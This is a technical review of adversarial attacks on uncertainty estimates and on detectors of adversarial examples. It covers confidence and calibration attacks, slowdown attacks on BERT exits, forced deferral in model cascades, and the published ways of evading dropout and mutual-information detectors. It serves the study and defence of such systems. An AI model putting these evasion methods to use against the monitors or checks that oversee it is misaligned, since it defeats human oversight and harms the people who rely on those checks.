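Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, attacked a wider range of methods. For each unfamiliar image, their attack raised the probability of whichever class the model currently favoured. The stabilizing attack that Ledda and colleagues described a year later uses the same idea. In one example, the model classified a picture of the digit 6 as a dog, and the attack raised its confidence in that answer above 90%.

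They trained models on CIFAR-10, tested them on house numbers and rejected every prediction with a top probability below 0.9. Besides deep ensembles and DUQ, they tested DUE and SNGP, which both put a Gaussian process on top of a network's features. The table shows the percentage of house numbers that each method rejected, ideally 100%.

| Method | No attack | About 4/255 | About 8/255 | About 16/255 |
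|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 53 | 39 | 59 | 76 |
| Deep ensemble trained on attacked images | 98 | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| DUQ | 100 | 72 | 13 | 4 |
| DUE | 95 | 81 | 80 | 82 |
| SNGP | 90 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

(The paper also gives 43% instead of 39% for the ordinary ensemble at the smallest budget.) The DUQ figures suggest that DUQ resisted the attack in the experiment by Ledda and colleagues at least partly because the attack was short, although the two experiments used different unfamiliar images.

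The ensemble's results are misleading. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so the strongest possible attack can't become weaker as the budget grows. But the ordinary ensemble rejected more house numbers at the two larger budgets than with no attack. Zeng and colleagues attacked the ensembles with a single full-sized step, which can overshoot the region where uncertainty is low, while they attacked the other methods with ten steps. This is a more likely cause than their suggestion that each dataset has its own best budget. When uncertainty rises with the budget in an over-confidence test, the tester should suspect the attack before concluding that the model is robust.

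The same caution applies to the ensemble trained on attacked images, which was also tested only against a single-step attack. Robustness also varied between datasets. DUE had held up well on house numbers, but when the models were trained on handwritten digits and tested on letters, an attack with a budget of 0.1 cut its rejection rate from 69% to 1%. DUQ's rate fell only from 98% to 78%.

In 2024, Feng and colleagues showed how much a single-step attack can miss. They mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with an equal number of house-number images, which were unfamiliar to the model, and altered the house-number images to lower their predictive entropy, with a budget of 8/255. They then averaged accuracy on the accepted images over rejection rates from 0 to 99%. This average is at most about 87.5%, if the score rejects every house-number image first, and about 12.5% if it rejects every CIFAR-10 photograph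 first.

With Monte Carlo dropout, this average was 77.5% before the attack, 75.3% after one step of FGSM and 15.3% after 40 steps of PGD. So dropout isn't safe, even though it did better than ensembles in the 2023 experiments. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sampling did better on a small network trained on digits and tested on clothing, but its average still fell from 83.9% to 47.2%, slightly worse than random rejection.

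### What the tests of 2025 and 2026 leave open

Later work has extended these attacks, but mainly against entropy. In 2025, Arce and colleagues let the attacker choose a target distribution and move the mean prediction towards it. If the target gives all the probability to the leading class, the objective is the same as in the stabilizing attack. When they lowered their digit-reading network's predictive entropy on letters and raised it on digits, accuracy on the accepted images dropped sharply at every rejection rate.

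Their method also corrects a bias that affects tests of dropout. Averaging a few random runs gives an unbiased estimate of p̄(c), but taking the logarithm introduces a small bias, which carries over to the gradient of −ln p̄(c). They removed this bias by combining estimates from different numbers of runs. A tester can also reduce it by using more runs per step.

*HALO* (2025) describes an attack that starts from a random point within the perturbation budget and makes the softmax output for unfamiliar images less even. The attack also significantly reduced the AUROC of a detector based on relative Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't depend on how even the probabilities are. Adding such a detector therefore doesn't fully protect against attacks on entropy.

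No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to attack an ensemble's mutual information directly, or to compare mutual information, predictive entropy and variance at equal budgets. The 2023 experiments measured only entropy and variance. In a 2024 follow-up, Ledda and colleagues tested only aleatoric scores, because most available robust models are single networks, and left epistemic scores to future work. Feng and colleagues attacked only total uncertainty because they had seen no advantage in the epistemic part. Kopetzki and colleagues attacked scores other than differential entropy as well, but in single networks, which have no ensemble members to bring into agreement.

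This gap matters because mutual information can be the best choice when nobody is attacking. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared epistemic uncertainty scores for dropout networks trained on ImageNet. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.876 at detecting CIFAR-100 images, while a score based on squared error, like the ensemble variance, had 0.753. A defender might choose mutual information based on such results without knowing how it holds up under attack.

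The stabilizing attack must eventually defeat mutual information too, because mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy. How large a budget this takes compared with the other two scores is an open question. To measure it, a defender could set the three thresholds to accept the same fraction of clean, familiar images, and then attack unfamiliar images that all three scores reject, so that each score is tested on the same images.

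For each budget, the defender would run the stabilizing attack and three others, which target predictive entropy, the logarithm of mutual information and the logarithm of variance. For each score, the defender would report the share of images that at least one of these attacks gets accepted. Recording all three scores for every altered image would also show whether an attack on one score leaves another high enough to reject the image.

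## Testing with inputs altered to make the model look uncertain

To test how well a score resists under-confidence attacks, a defender takes clean images that the system accepts and counts how many an attacker can make the system reject at each perturbation budget.

### Where each score can rise

Predictive entropy is high wherever two classes tie for the highest probability in the mean prediction. That probability is then at most 1/2, and entropy is never less than the negative logarithm of the highest probability, so it is at least 0.693 nats for any number of classes. A system that rejects inputs with entropy above 0.5 nats therefore rejects every input on a decision boundary. An attacker who can change the predicted class within the perturbation budget can also stop at the boundary. So if ordinary adversarial examples work against a model, under-confidence attacks on its entropy will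 usually work too.

Mutual information and variance have no such guarantee, because the members may all agree that the classes are tied. Their values at the boundary depend on how far apart the members' log-odds already were. For the five members with log-odds of 2 to 6 in the earlier over-confidence example, a shift of −4 raises the variance and increases mutual information from 0.023 to 0.176 nats. If all five had started at 4, both scores would have stayed at zero, and the attacker would have had to make the members disagree to raise them.

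For entropy, the usual objective is to pull the prediction towards equal probabilities. In 2024, Ledda and colleagues minimised

−(1/C) Σₖ ln p(k)

over the allowed changes, where p is the network's prediction and C the number of classes. This is smallest when every class has probability 1/C, which is also where entropy is highest, but it gives a much stronger signal from a confident start. Suppose a two-class network predicts 0.9999. Changing the log-odds changes entropy at a rate of only 0.0009 per unit, and changes this objective at a rate of 0.5. This hardly matters for PGD, but a method whose steps are proportional to the gradient would barely move if it followed entropy itself.

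Attacks that follow epistemic uncertainty have mostly used it to cause wrong labels. In *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty of the deep learning models to generate adversarial samples*, steps that combined the gradients of the loss and of the uncertainty fooled the network more often than either gradient alone. *Localized Uncertainty Attacks* (Dia, Karaletsos and colleagues, 2021) used mutual information to choose which pixels to alter. A second network was trained to select part of each image, with rewards for selections that had high mutual information and led to a wrong label, and penalties for large selections. Against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, an ordinary attack cut accuracy from 92.2% to zero by changing 87% of the pixel values, and the localized version did the same by changing 55%. A defender who uses mutual information to reject altered images needs it to be high on the finished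 image, which these accuracy figures don't measure.

### Steering an expectation or the whole prediction

Arce and colleagues describe two general attacks on Bayesian models. The first, a point attack, moves a chosen expectation towards a target. The attacker picks a function g of the input and the outcome, and a target value G\*, and solves

minimise ‖E[g(x′, y)] − G\*‖² over all x′ within the budget

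where the expectation runs over the model's prediction for the altered input x′. If g is the outcome itself, the attack moves the predicted mean. If g is a vector with a 1 for the class that occurs and 0 elsewhere, the expectation is the mean prediction, and a target of 1/C for every class raises predictive entropy. The gradient is a product of two expectations, and they estimate each from its own random samples so that the product is right on average.

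The second attack steers the whole predictive distribution towards one that the attacker has written down, π_A:

minimise KL(π_A(y) ‖ p(y | x′, D)) over all x′ within the budget

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With equal probabilities as the target, this is the objective of Ledda and colleagues plus a constant.

Both attacks targeted a Bayesian network with two hidden layers of ten units each, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The unfamiliar images came from notMNIST, a set of the letters A to J. One version of each attack raised the predictive entropy of digits, and another lowered that of letters. A budget limited the Euclidean length of the change to each image. A budget of 0.5 allows a change of about 4.6/255 per pixel if spread evenly over an image with brightness from 0 to 1. At that budget, raising the entropy of digits made entropy nearly useless for telling digits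 from letters. Lowering the entropy of letters was harder, but the same budget still nearly removed the difference in entropy between letters and digits.

The two attacks did about equally well on letters, but the distribution attack did better on digits, probably because of the shape of the objectives. At a two-class prediction of 0.9999, the point attack's squared distance changes by only 0.0002 per unit of log-odds, while the distribution attack's divergence changes by 0.5. The network's predictions on digits start out confident, and both algorithms take steps proportional to the gradient, so the point attack starts very slowly on digits. A defender who tested only the point attack would have overestimated the network's robustness.

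### Why variance in regression is hard to raise

By the law of total variance, a prediction's variance is the sum of noise variance and epistemic variance. When the noise is constant, changing the input can raise only the epistemic variance, which is small near the training data. In the linear regression tests, the noise variance was 1, and the attacker tried to quadruple the total variance without changing the predicted mean.

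Raising the variance substantially requires a large change to the input. With ten training points and two independent inputs of unit variance, the epistemic part is roughly the squared distance from the centre of the data divided by 11. Arce and colleagues attacked the point (0.43, 0.33), where the variance is about 1.03. A change of length 2 can raise the variance to about 1.6, and quadrupling it would take a change of about 5.3. With the 700 training points of their larger test, quadrupling it would take a change of about 45, which anybody checking the inputs would notice.

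In one reported exception, the two inputs were almost perfectly correlated, and an attack with a budget of 2 raised the variance even though the dataset had 1,000 points. Correlated inputs leave one direction poorly covered by the data, and the attacker can move the input in that direction. But by the same formula, the variance can't have risen by more than about 5% if the noise variance was still 1, and the attack also shifted the mean.

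Their tests on real data need careful reading for the same reason. The target had twice the original mean and four times the original variance, and success meant a lower divergence from that target. For Californian house prices, the divergence fell from 4.00 to 0.82 at a budget of 0.2 and was 0.89 at 0.5. A normal distribution with the target's mean but the original variance has a divergence of 0.81. The attack therefore seems to have moved the mean to the target but barely changed the variance.

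The attacker could change a Bayesian neural network's predictions more. With the same kind of target and a budget of 0.7, altering a wine's reported chemistry noticeably raised both the mean and the variance of its predicted quality. The predicted probability of a quality above 7.5 rose from almost zero to over 0.9.

### Attacking with partial knowledge

Arce and colleagues also tested attackers who knew less about the wine model. The point attack was meant to raise a wine's expected value from about 1.4 to 3, and an attacker with full knowledge achieved this at a budget of 0.5. Attackers who knew only the seven most predictive of the eleven inputs missed the target by 0.43 on average. The average miss was 0.73 for those with a third of the training data and 1.36 for those who knew only the seven least predictive inputs.

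The distribution attack also transferred well, except when the attacker had only the least predictive inputs. At small budgets, the attacker with the seven best inputs beat the one with full knowledge. This couldn't happen with a perfect search, because the full-knowledge attacker knows everything the other does, so the full-knowledge results understate the danger at those budgets. An attacker who is unsure which model the victim uses can average over several candidates, weighting each by how likely it seems.

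Attacks meant to raise only the variance did not transfer. In the linear model, an attacker who fitted different data from the same source, with a different prior, failed at every budget tested. Arce and colleagues take this as a sign that secrecy can help. This evidence may be weaker than it looks, because the target also fixed the mean. An attacker with slightly wrong coefficients shifts the mean by accident, which counts as failure under the divergence measure even if the variance has risen.

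### Making wrong answers look surer than right ones

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that raises the uncertainty of correct predictions and lowers that of wrong ones without changing any predicted label. The attack alters the image in a single step of size ε, using the signs of the confidence score's gradient to lower the score if the prediction is correct and raise it if the prediction is wrong. If the step changes the label, the attacker halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times, and leaves the image unaltered if every attempt changes the label.

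In one example, a network had low confidence that a picture of binoculars showed a tank and high confidence that a picture of a real tank did. After the attack, it was more confident in the wrong label than in the correct one.

The attack was tested on ImageNet using gradients from substitute networks instead of the victim network. The table gives the error rate on accepted predictions, in percent, averaged over all rejection rates. A score that ranks images at random would give the network's overall error rate, shown in the last column.

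| Network and score | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.05 | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet50, top probability | 7.0 | 14.2 | 43.7 | 45.7 | 24.0 |
| Five ResNet50s, attacked through other ResNet50s | 6.4 | 8.3 | 27.9 | 38.1 | 22.4 |
| Five ResNet50s, attacked through other architectures | 6.4 | 7.5 | 18.2 | 29.1 | 22.4 |
| MobileNetV2 with dropout, predictive entropy | 9.5 | 10.4 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 28.2 |
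| VGG16 with dropout, predictive entropy | 8.6 | 9.5 | 18.9 | 26.1 | 26.8 |

At an ε of 0.005, about 1.3 of the 255 brightness steps, the ensemble's score was already worse than random when the attacker had substitutes of the same architecture. For the dropout networks, the largest attack made the score about as good as random but did not reverse it. Running dropout 10 or 30 times made almost no difference.

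Galil and El-Yaniv found that larger ensembles resisted attack better, and that even the smallest was more robust than a single ResNet50. In Ledda and colleagues' 2023 experiments, however, the ensemble did worse than dropout. The table can't resolve this disagreement, because the attacks on the dropout networks used gradients from ResNet50s, which resemble the ensemble's members much more than they resemble MobileNetV2 or VGG16. An attacker with full access to the ensemble raised its average error about eightfold with an ε of 0.005.

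Attacking the top probability of a single run with dropout switched off damaged predictive entropy more than attacking predictive entropy directly, when the attacker had full access to the dropout network and used larger values of ε. Ledda and colleagues found a similarly surprising result for variance.

The attacker's main obstacle is needing the true labels, though Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that another accurate model could substitute for them. Some attackers won't need labels. For example, someone who wants to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence in every "approve" and lower it in every "refuse", whether or not the decision is correct.

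None of these tests used mutual information or ensemble variance. The ensemble's score was the average probability of the predicted class, so the tests didn't measure how well a score based on disagreement between the ensemble's members would resist these alterations.

### Four attacks on calibration

A model is calibrated if, among predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, describe four ways to enlarge that gap without changing any predicted label:

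- The under-confidence attack shrinks the lead of the predicted class over the runner-up.
- The over-confidence attack raises the probability of the predicted class towards 1.
- The maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones, as Galil and El-Yaniv do, so it needs the true labels too.
- The random confidence attack draws a target confidence at random for each input and moves towards it, which leaves less extreme values that mean very little.

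The maximum miscalibration attack could in theory raise the calibration error of a model with K classes and accuracy q to 1 − q/K, by giving every wrong answer a confidence of 1 and every right answer a confidence of 1/K.

The table gives results for a ResNet50 on CIFAR-100. The model's accuracy was 88.1% throughout. The attacker had no access to the weights and searched by submitting altered images and reading the outputs.

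| Attack | Average confidence | Calibration error | Average queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 0.052 | – |
| Under-confidence | 46.5% | 0.540 | 74 |
| Over-confidence | 99.6% | 0.124 | 16 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 50.2% | 0.606 | 73 |
| Random confidence | 51.4% | 0.558 | 69 |

The over-confidence attack did the least damage because the network was right most of the time. On the same architecture trained on Caltech-101, which had an accuracy of 96.6%, the attack slightly improved calibration, lowering the error from 0.035 to 0.028. Calibration error over a mixed test set is therefore a poor way to judge over-confidence attacks, because they cause harm on the inputs the model gets wrong.

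These attacks were also harder to detect than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-100, a detector that checks an image's frequencies for traces of an attack had a perfect AUROC on ordinary black-box attacks, but only 0.705 on under-confidence attacks and 0.523 on over-confidence attacks.

Obadinma and colleagues altered images to make one network, a vision transformer, under-confident, then gave them to an ensemble of that transformer and a ResNet50. The ensemble's average confidence fell from 92.0% to 70.8%, or to 63.7% when the attacker used PGD. Attacking one member could also easily raise mutual information and variance, since it should lower that member's confidence more than the other's, but Obadinma and colleagues didn't measure either score.

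### Raising uncertainty to use up somebody's computation

Some systems respond to uncertainty by using more computation instead of asking a person. *A Panda?* (2020) attacks multi-exit networks, which stop at an early layer once they meet a stopping rule. Small changes to the image keep the network from meeting this rule, so it runs for longer and the owner pays for the extra computation.

*BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (2023) extends this to language models and offers a rare comparison between an entropy rule and an agreement rule. DeeBERT stops when the entropy at an exit is low enough, while PABEE stops when several consecutive exits give the same prediction. The attack slowed PABEE more than DeeBERT. Exits of one network aren't members of an ensemble, but this result is evidence against the idea that agreement is always harder to disturb than entropy.

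The newest attack of this kind targets cascades, in which a cheap model answers first and passes the question to an expensive one if its confidence is low. In *Forced Deferral*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) put a patterned frame 16 pixels wide around an image to lower the cheap model's confidence, so that the user gets the better model at the provider's expense. The same frame works on many images, and a frame trained on one set of questions also worked on two others. The attacker doesn't know which confidence score the provider uses.

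Liu and colleagues divide the model's logits for the clean input by 3 or 4 and use the resulting flatter distribution as the target, instead of equal probabilities. This target keeps the candidate words in the same order but narrows the gaps between them. On MMMU, a set of exam-style questions about images, altering inputs toward this target lowered all three confidence scores of a small Gemma model. The probability of the answer fell from 0.87 to 0.04, a score based on the probability of the whole response from 0.86 to 0.49, and the overlap between five sampled responses from 0.55 to 0.30.

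The score understates the drop in overlap because it includes each response's overlap with itself, which is always 1, so with five responses it can't go below 0.2. Without those terms, the average overlap fell from about 0.44 to about 0.13. But all five responses came from one model, and samples from a flattened distribution will differ, so the result doesn't show that separate models would have disagreed. The frame is also plainly visible, which makes this a different threat from a change of a few brightness steps.

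A model's owner can raise its uncertainty without altering the inputs. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) describes an institution that trains its model to give uncertain predictions for chosen groups of people, then cites that uncertainty to justify turning them away. Tests on altered inputs won't detect this, but checking calibration within each group might.

### Is raising uncertainty easier than lowering it?

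Several of these results suggest that entropy is harder to lower than to raise, but most of them compare different starting points, as Arce and colleagues do with digits and letters. In a two-class model whose members agree, going from a confident prediction to a tie takes the same change in log-odds as going back, so the difference in difficulty must come from something else, possibly disagreement between members. If two members both have log-odds of 0, raising both by 3 lowers predictive entropy from 0.693 to 0.191. If they start at −3 and 3, the same increase lowers it only to 0.564, because one member has just reached a tie. Members ought to disagree on letters, which would make the entropy of those images harder to lower.

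Obadinma and colleagues controlled for starting confidence by choosing images with a confidence near 80% or 90% and trying to move it 10 percentage points up or down. On CIFAR-100, lowering a ResNet50's confidence from 80% took 6.5 queries on average and raising it took 9.8. But the two changes aren't equal in log-odds. Going from 80% to 70% is a change of 0.54, while going from 80% to 90% is a change of 0.81, which is 1.5 times as large and matches the ratio of the queries. The comparison is even more uneven from 90%, since no finite change in log-odds reaches 100%.

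Lowering confidence does seem to be easier than raising it on some networks, and the vision transformer is the more convincing example. Starting from 80% confidence, it took 8.8 queries to lower confidence and 55.8 to raise it, a gap much too wide for the log-odds to explain. Over the whole CIFAR-100 test set, however, the order reversed for the ResNet50, with 74 queries to lower confidence and 16 to raise it. Most of its predictions were already so confident that the over-confidence attack stopped after one query.

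Kopetzki and colleagues come closest to a fair test of whether raising or lowering uncertainty does more harm. Using the same attack, budget and score (the differential entropy of a Dirichlet distribution), they raised the scores of familiar images in one experiment and lowered the scores of unfamiliar images in the other. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, and the unfamiliar ones were house numbers. They measured how well each of four models still separated the two sets by the area under the precision–recall curve, in percent, where higher is better. At a budget of 0.5, two models did about equally badly in both experiments. The third scored 28.9 when the attacker raised the familiar images' scores and 20.8 when the attacker lowered the unfamiliar images' scores, so lowering did more harm. The fourth scored 21.7 and 34.6, so raising did more harm, but at a budget of 0.1 lowering harmed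 it more.

Networks trained on attacked images tend to be more vulnerable to attacks that lower their uncertainty than to attacks that raise it. Ledda and colleagues (2024) measured how far each attack moved the gap between accuracy and confidence, and lowering uncertainty moved it further on seven of eight ImageNet networks and 11 of 15 CIFAR-10 networks. Such networks start out less confident, so their entropy has more room to fall. The comparison probably understates the effect of raising uncertainty, though, because that attack was free to change the predicted labels, and any loss of accuracy offsets part of the loss of confidence.

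A fairer comparison would start both attacks from the same images, on the same model, with the same budget and number of steps. It would use images with scores near the middle of the clean range and count how many the attacker can push above the 75th percentile and how many below the 25th. Percentiles also make the results comparable across scores. Both attacks must follow the same rule about whether the predicted label can change, because keeping the label forces an attack that raises uncertainty to stop at the decision boundary but hardly restricts one that lowers it. For mutual information and variance, the search should also begin from a random point within the budget around each image, because these scores are flat where the members agree.

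## Checking a claim that uncertainty detects adversarial examples

The attacks described so far mostly target the uncertainty score, and many leave the predicted class unchanged. An ordinary adversarial example is meant only to cause a wrong label. Since 2017, several research groups have claimed that such images can be detected because a model is more uncertain about them than about unaltered images. If so, a hospital that already sends uncertain scans to a doctor would also catch most scans that someone had altered to cause a wrong diagnosis. The history of this claim shows how a weak test can make a detector look good.

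### Dropout variance as a detector

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) started from the idea that natural images lie on a manifold, a small part of the space of all possible images. If an attack pushes an image off the manifold, the model's predictions for it are guesses, which should vary. They ran each image through a dropout network 50 times and used the ensemble variance as a detector. They also measured how densely training images of the predicted class surrounded each image in the network's internal features.

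The table shows how often an attack raised the variance of an image. The basic iterative method is PGD without the random start, and the Jacobian saliency attack makes large changes to a few pixels.

| Attack | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| Basic iterative method, stopping at the first wrong label | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| Basic iterative method, continuing well past it | 60.7% | 4.0% |
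| Jacobian saliency attack | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 98.5% | 92.9% |

The 4.0% figure should have raised doubts about the claim. As with the auto-target attack, uncertainty peaks near the decision boundary and falls beyond it. When the attack continued past the boundary, nearly every CIFAR-10 photograph ended up with no more variance than before the attack, even though the attack wasn't designed to avoid the detector.

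Feinman and colleagues nevertheless report an AUROC of 0.954 for the same attack on CIFAR-10. Their classifier combined variance with density, and its training data included attacked images. It could have relied on density alone, which fell for 98.8% of the photographs, or learned to treat low variance as a sign of attack. The figure therefore isn't evidence that high variance reveals an attack.

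### An attacker who knows about the detector

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors, including this one, against attackers who knew different amounts about the defense. With 30 dropout runs and a variance threshold of 0.02, the detector caught 96% of the MNIST images altered by FGSM or the Jacobian saliency attack, with under 1% false alarms. When the attacker used Carlini and Wagner's own stronger attack but didn't know about the detector, the detector caught 75% of the altered images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

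They then tried to fool the detector as well as the classifier. In their first attempt, they added an eleventh class, "detected", which the combined system chose whenever the variance was above the threshold, and searched for images that this system assigned to the wrong digit. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting images, so a tester who stopped there would have thought it fairly robust.

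The search had failed for a technical reason. Variance depends on probabilities, whose gradients differ by orders of magnitude from one image to another, so no single setting could balance the variance against the size of the change. Their second attempt left variance out and worked with logits. For a target class t, it minimised

‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zⱼ(x′)ᵢ − Zⱼ(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Here Zⱼ gives the logits under one fixed dropout pattern j, and c weights misclassification against the size of the change. Each pattern's term shrinks as the target class's lead over the other classes grows, until that lead reaches κ. If every pattern gives the same confident wrong answer, the variance is low even though the attacker never computes it. By the upper bound given earlier, a mean prediction of 99% for any class keeps the variance below 0.02.

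This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On MNIST, the average length of the change rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which made the change nearly visible. On CIFAR-10, the length rose about fivefold to 1.1, or about 5/255 per pixel value if spread evenly, and people still couldn't see the change. An attacker who lacked the weights and trained a similar network on different data succeeded 90% of the time on MNIST.

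Carlini and Wagner considered the dropout detector the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken". An attacker can still evade it, but needs a larger change to the input, because the change has to work on dropout runs that the attack hasn't used.

### Bayesian networks and Gaussian processes

Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, compared four approximate Bayesian methods on MNIST. Predictive entropy, mutual information and the share of members voting against the majority all rose under attack, and they concluded that such networks could be considered for detection. But they tested only one attack, FGSM, and random noise raised the scores similarly. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, found that uncertainty thresholds rejected adversarial examples in many cases, even without tuning.

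A year later the same group reached the opposite conclusion. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, looked for the smallest change δ that met two conditions:

confidence(x + δ) > 0.95 and uncertainty(x + δ) ≤ uncertainty(x)

where the confidence is in the wrong label. They attacked a Gaussian process classifier, because its uncertainty varies more smoothly with the input than that of a Bayesian neural network. The attack worked on every example, although the confidence often stopped at about 0.948. The condition on uncertainty cost the attacker almost nothing. For telling 3s from 8s, it raised the average size of the change from 0.029 to 0.030, and for spam messages from 0.006 to 0.008.

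They then gave the altered examples to a Bayesian neural network that the attack hadn't used, and it misclassified many of them with high confidence and low variance. When the examples came from an attack on an ordinary network instead, wrong answers had higher variance than right ones, as usual. Variance on the same Bayesian network therefore seemed to be a reliable sign of error under one attack but failed under the other. These were small two-class tasks, with a Gaussian process fitted to only 750 examples, but a single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim that wrong answers have high uncertainty.

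### Smith and Gal's case for mutual information

Smith and Gal stated the claim most carefully. They also assumed that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, but they distinguished between measures of uncertainty. They expected mutual information to detect adversarial examples better than predictive entropy, which would also flag ambiguous natural images, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7.

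The test used the pixel blends and autoencoder blends described earlier. Halfway between the two digits in each of 3,000 random pairs, the distribution of mutual information differed clearly between the two kinds of blend, while entropy couldn't separate them.

This is good evidence that mutual information distinguishes unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because nobody had chosen the pixel blends to keep mutual information low. When Smith and Gal mapped the scores over a two-dimensional code for digits, they found "holes" where mutual information was low but should have been high. In these regions the dropout network confidently classified nonsense images, including a shapeless one that it labelled a 2. An ensemble of several dropout networks filled some of the holes, but an attacker could still search for those that remained.

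Their main experiment used photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet trained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer with dropout and a new layer, and ran each image through the network 20 times. The detector had to distinguish adversarial photographs from a mixture of clean ones and ones with random noise. The momentum method in the table is an iterative attack that carries part of each step over into the next. Attack budgets are given in brightness steps out of 255.

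| Attack and budget | AUROC, predictive entropy | AUROC, mutual information | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative, 5 | 0.071 | 0.728 | 90% |
| Basic iterative, 10 | 0.069 | 0.708 | 92% |
| Momentum, 5 | 0.048 | 0.657 | 92% |
| Momentum, 10 | 0.053 | 0.661 | 91% |
| One step, 5 | 0.426 | 0.557 | 56% |
| One step, 10 | 0.480 | 0.529 | 55% |

An AUROC of 0.071 means that an altered photograph had higher entropy than an unaltered one only 7% of the time, so the model was usually more certain about the altered photographs. Entropy was therefore still informative, and flagging low entropy instead of high would have given an AUROC of 0.929, better than mutual information. That rule would be of little use in practice, though, because it also flags the easiest photographs, and an attacker could evade it by stopping the alteration nearer the decision boundary.

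The altered photographs had lower entropy but higher mutual information, as the theory predicted. This is possible even though entropy is the upper limit on mutual information. If four dropout runs all give a clean photograph probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two classes, its entropy is 0.673 and its mutual information is 0. If they give an altered photograph probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.8 for the wrong class, its entropy is only 0.220, but its mutual information is 0.053.

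Smith and Gal wrote that dropout alone was not a convincing defence, and that an attacker with full access to the network could still fool it with invisible changes to the input. They attributed this weakness to dropout underestimating uncertainty, and expected better approximations to be harder to fool.

### Three errors in the code

Feng and colleagues examined the published code and found three errors.

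The first error was that the code left batch normalisation in training mode. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network, using the average and spread of the current batch of images during training, and it should use fixed values afterwards. Because it was still in training mode, each image's score depended partly on the others in its batch. The code scored clean, noisy and altered images in separate batches, so this dependence could reveal which kind an image was. A real detector doesn't receive its inputs sorted by kind.

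Next, the code clipped the noisy images' pixel values to between 0 and 1, although they ran from 0 to 255. This erased most of the picture and made all the noisy images look very similar. Their mutual information was very low, so the detector accepted them easily, which can raise the AUROC a good deal. Suppose half of the unaltered photographs were noisy and all the noisy ones scored below the altered photographs. They would contribute 0.5 to the AUROC of 0.728. The clean photographs would contribute the other 0.228, so the AUROC against clean photographs alone would be 0.456, slightly worse than chance.

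Finally, the attack applied the softmax twice, because the network already produced probabilities and the attack software treated them as logits. With ten classes, a prediction of (1, 0, …, 0) becomes 23% for the first class and 8.5% for each of the others. Feng and colleagues say that this weakens the attack. But with two classes the effect should be small. The output of the second softmax still rises and falls with the probability of the true class, so the gradient keeps its signs, and these attacks use only the signs. The second softmax would matter only where it made the gradient small enough to round to zero. The other two errors probably contributed more to the good result.

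After correcting the code, Feng and colleagues reran the intended ten-step attack with a budget of 10/255. They plotted accuracy on the accepted images against the share of images rejected. Accuracy should rise with the share rejected if the detector rejects altered images first. The curve was essentially flat, so detection was no better than chance, and mutual information did no better than predictive entropy. When the attack used 40 steps, the detector began to reject clean images before altered ones. A stronger attack first fooled the network with dropout switched off, then used 40 steps to lower the uncertainty. It cut accuracy to 2% and also fooled the detector.

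### Four inference methods under attack

Feng and colleagues also ran new tests with better approximations than dropout, which are relevant to Smith and Gal's hope. Besides Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Monte Carlo dropout, they used two kinds of variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior. One fits a separate bell curve to each weight, and the other fits the distribution of the functions the network computes.

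Half the images in each test set were clean and half were altered. The PGD attack used 40 steps to cause a wrong label and did not target uncertainty. A second attack, PGD+, added 40 steps that lowered uncertainty while keeping the image within the same maximum distance from the original. The table shows accuracy on accepted images, averaged over rejection rates from 0 to 99%.

| Method | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | Fashion-MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, PGD+ |
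|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 63.2 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 24.6 | 27.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| Variational, weights | 35.3 | 20.3 | 30.7 | 24.9 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| Variational, functions | 38.8 | 17.5 | 30.9 | 24.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

A detector that rejects images at random scores 50 on this scale. The limits given earlier, 87.5 for a perfect detector and 12.5 for a completely reversed one, assume that accuracy changes linearly as the system rejects more images. But when a perfect detector has rejected a share r of the images, accuracy on the rest is 0.5/(1 − r) until r reaches one half. The limits are then about 85 and 15, so dropout's 15.3 in the earlier test with house numbers was about as low as the measure goes.

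Most of the results are far below 50, even under PGD, which was not aimed at lowering uncertainty. The networks had become more certain about the altered images than about the clean ones, as in the 4.0% result that Feinman and colleagues had reported seven years earlier. The averages under FGSM were much higher, between 62 and 89, but they are inflated because the networks still classified some of the altered images correctly. On MNIST, the function-space method got 42% of the altered images right, so its accuracy was already about 71% before it rejected any images.

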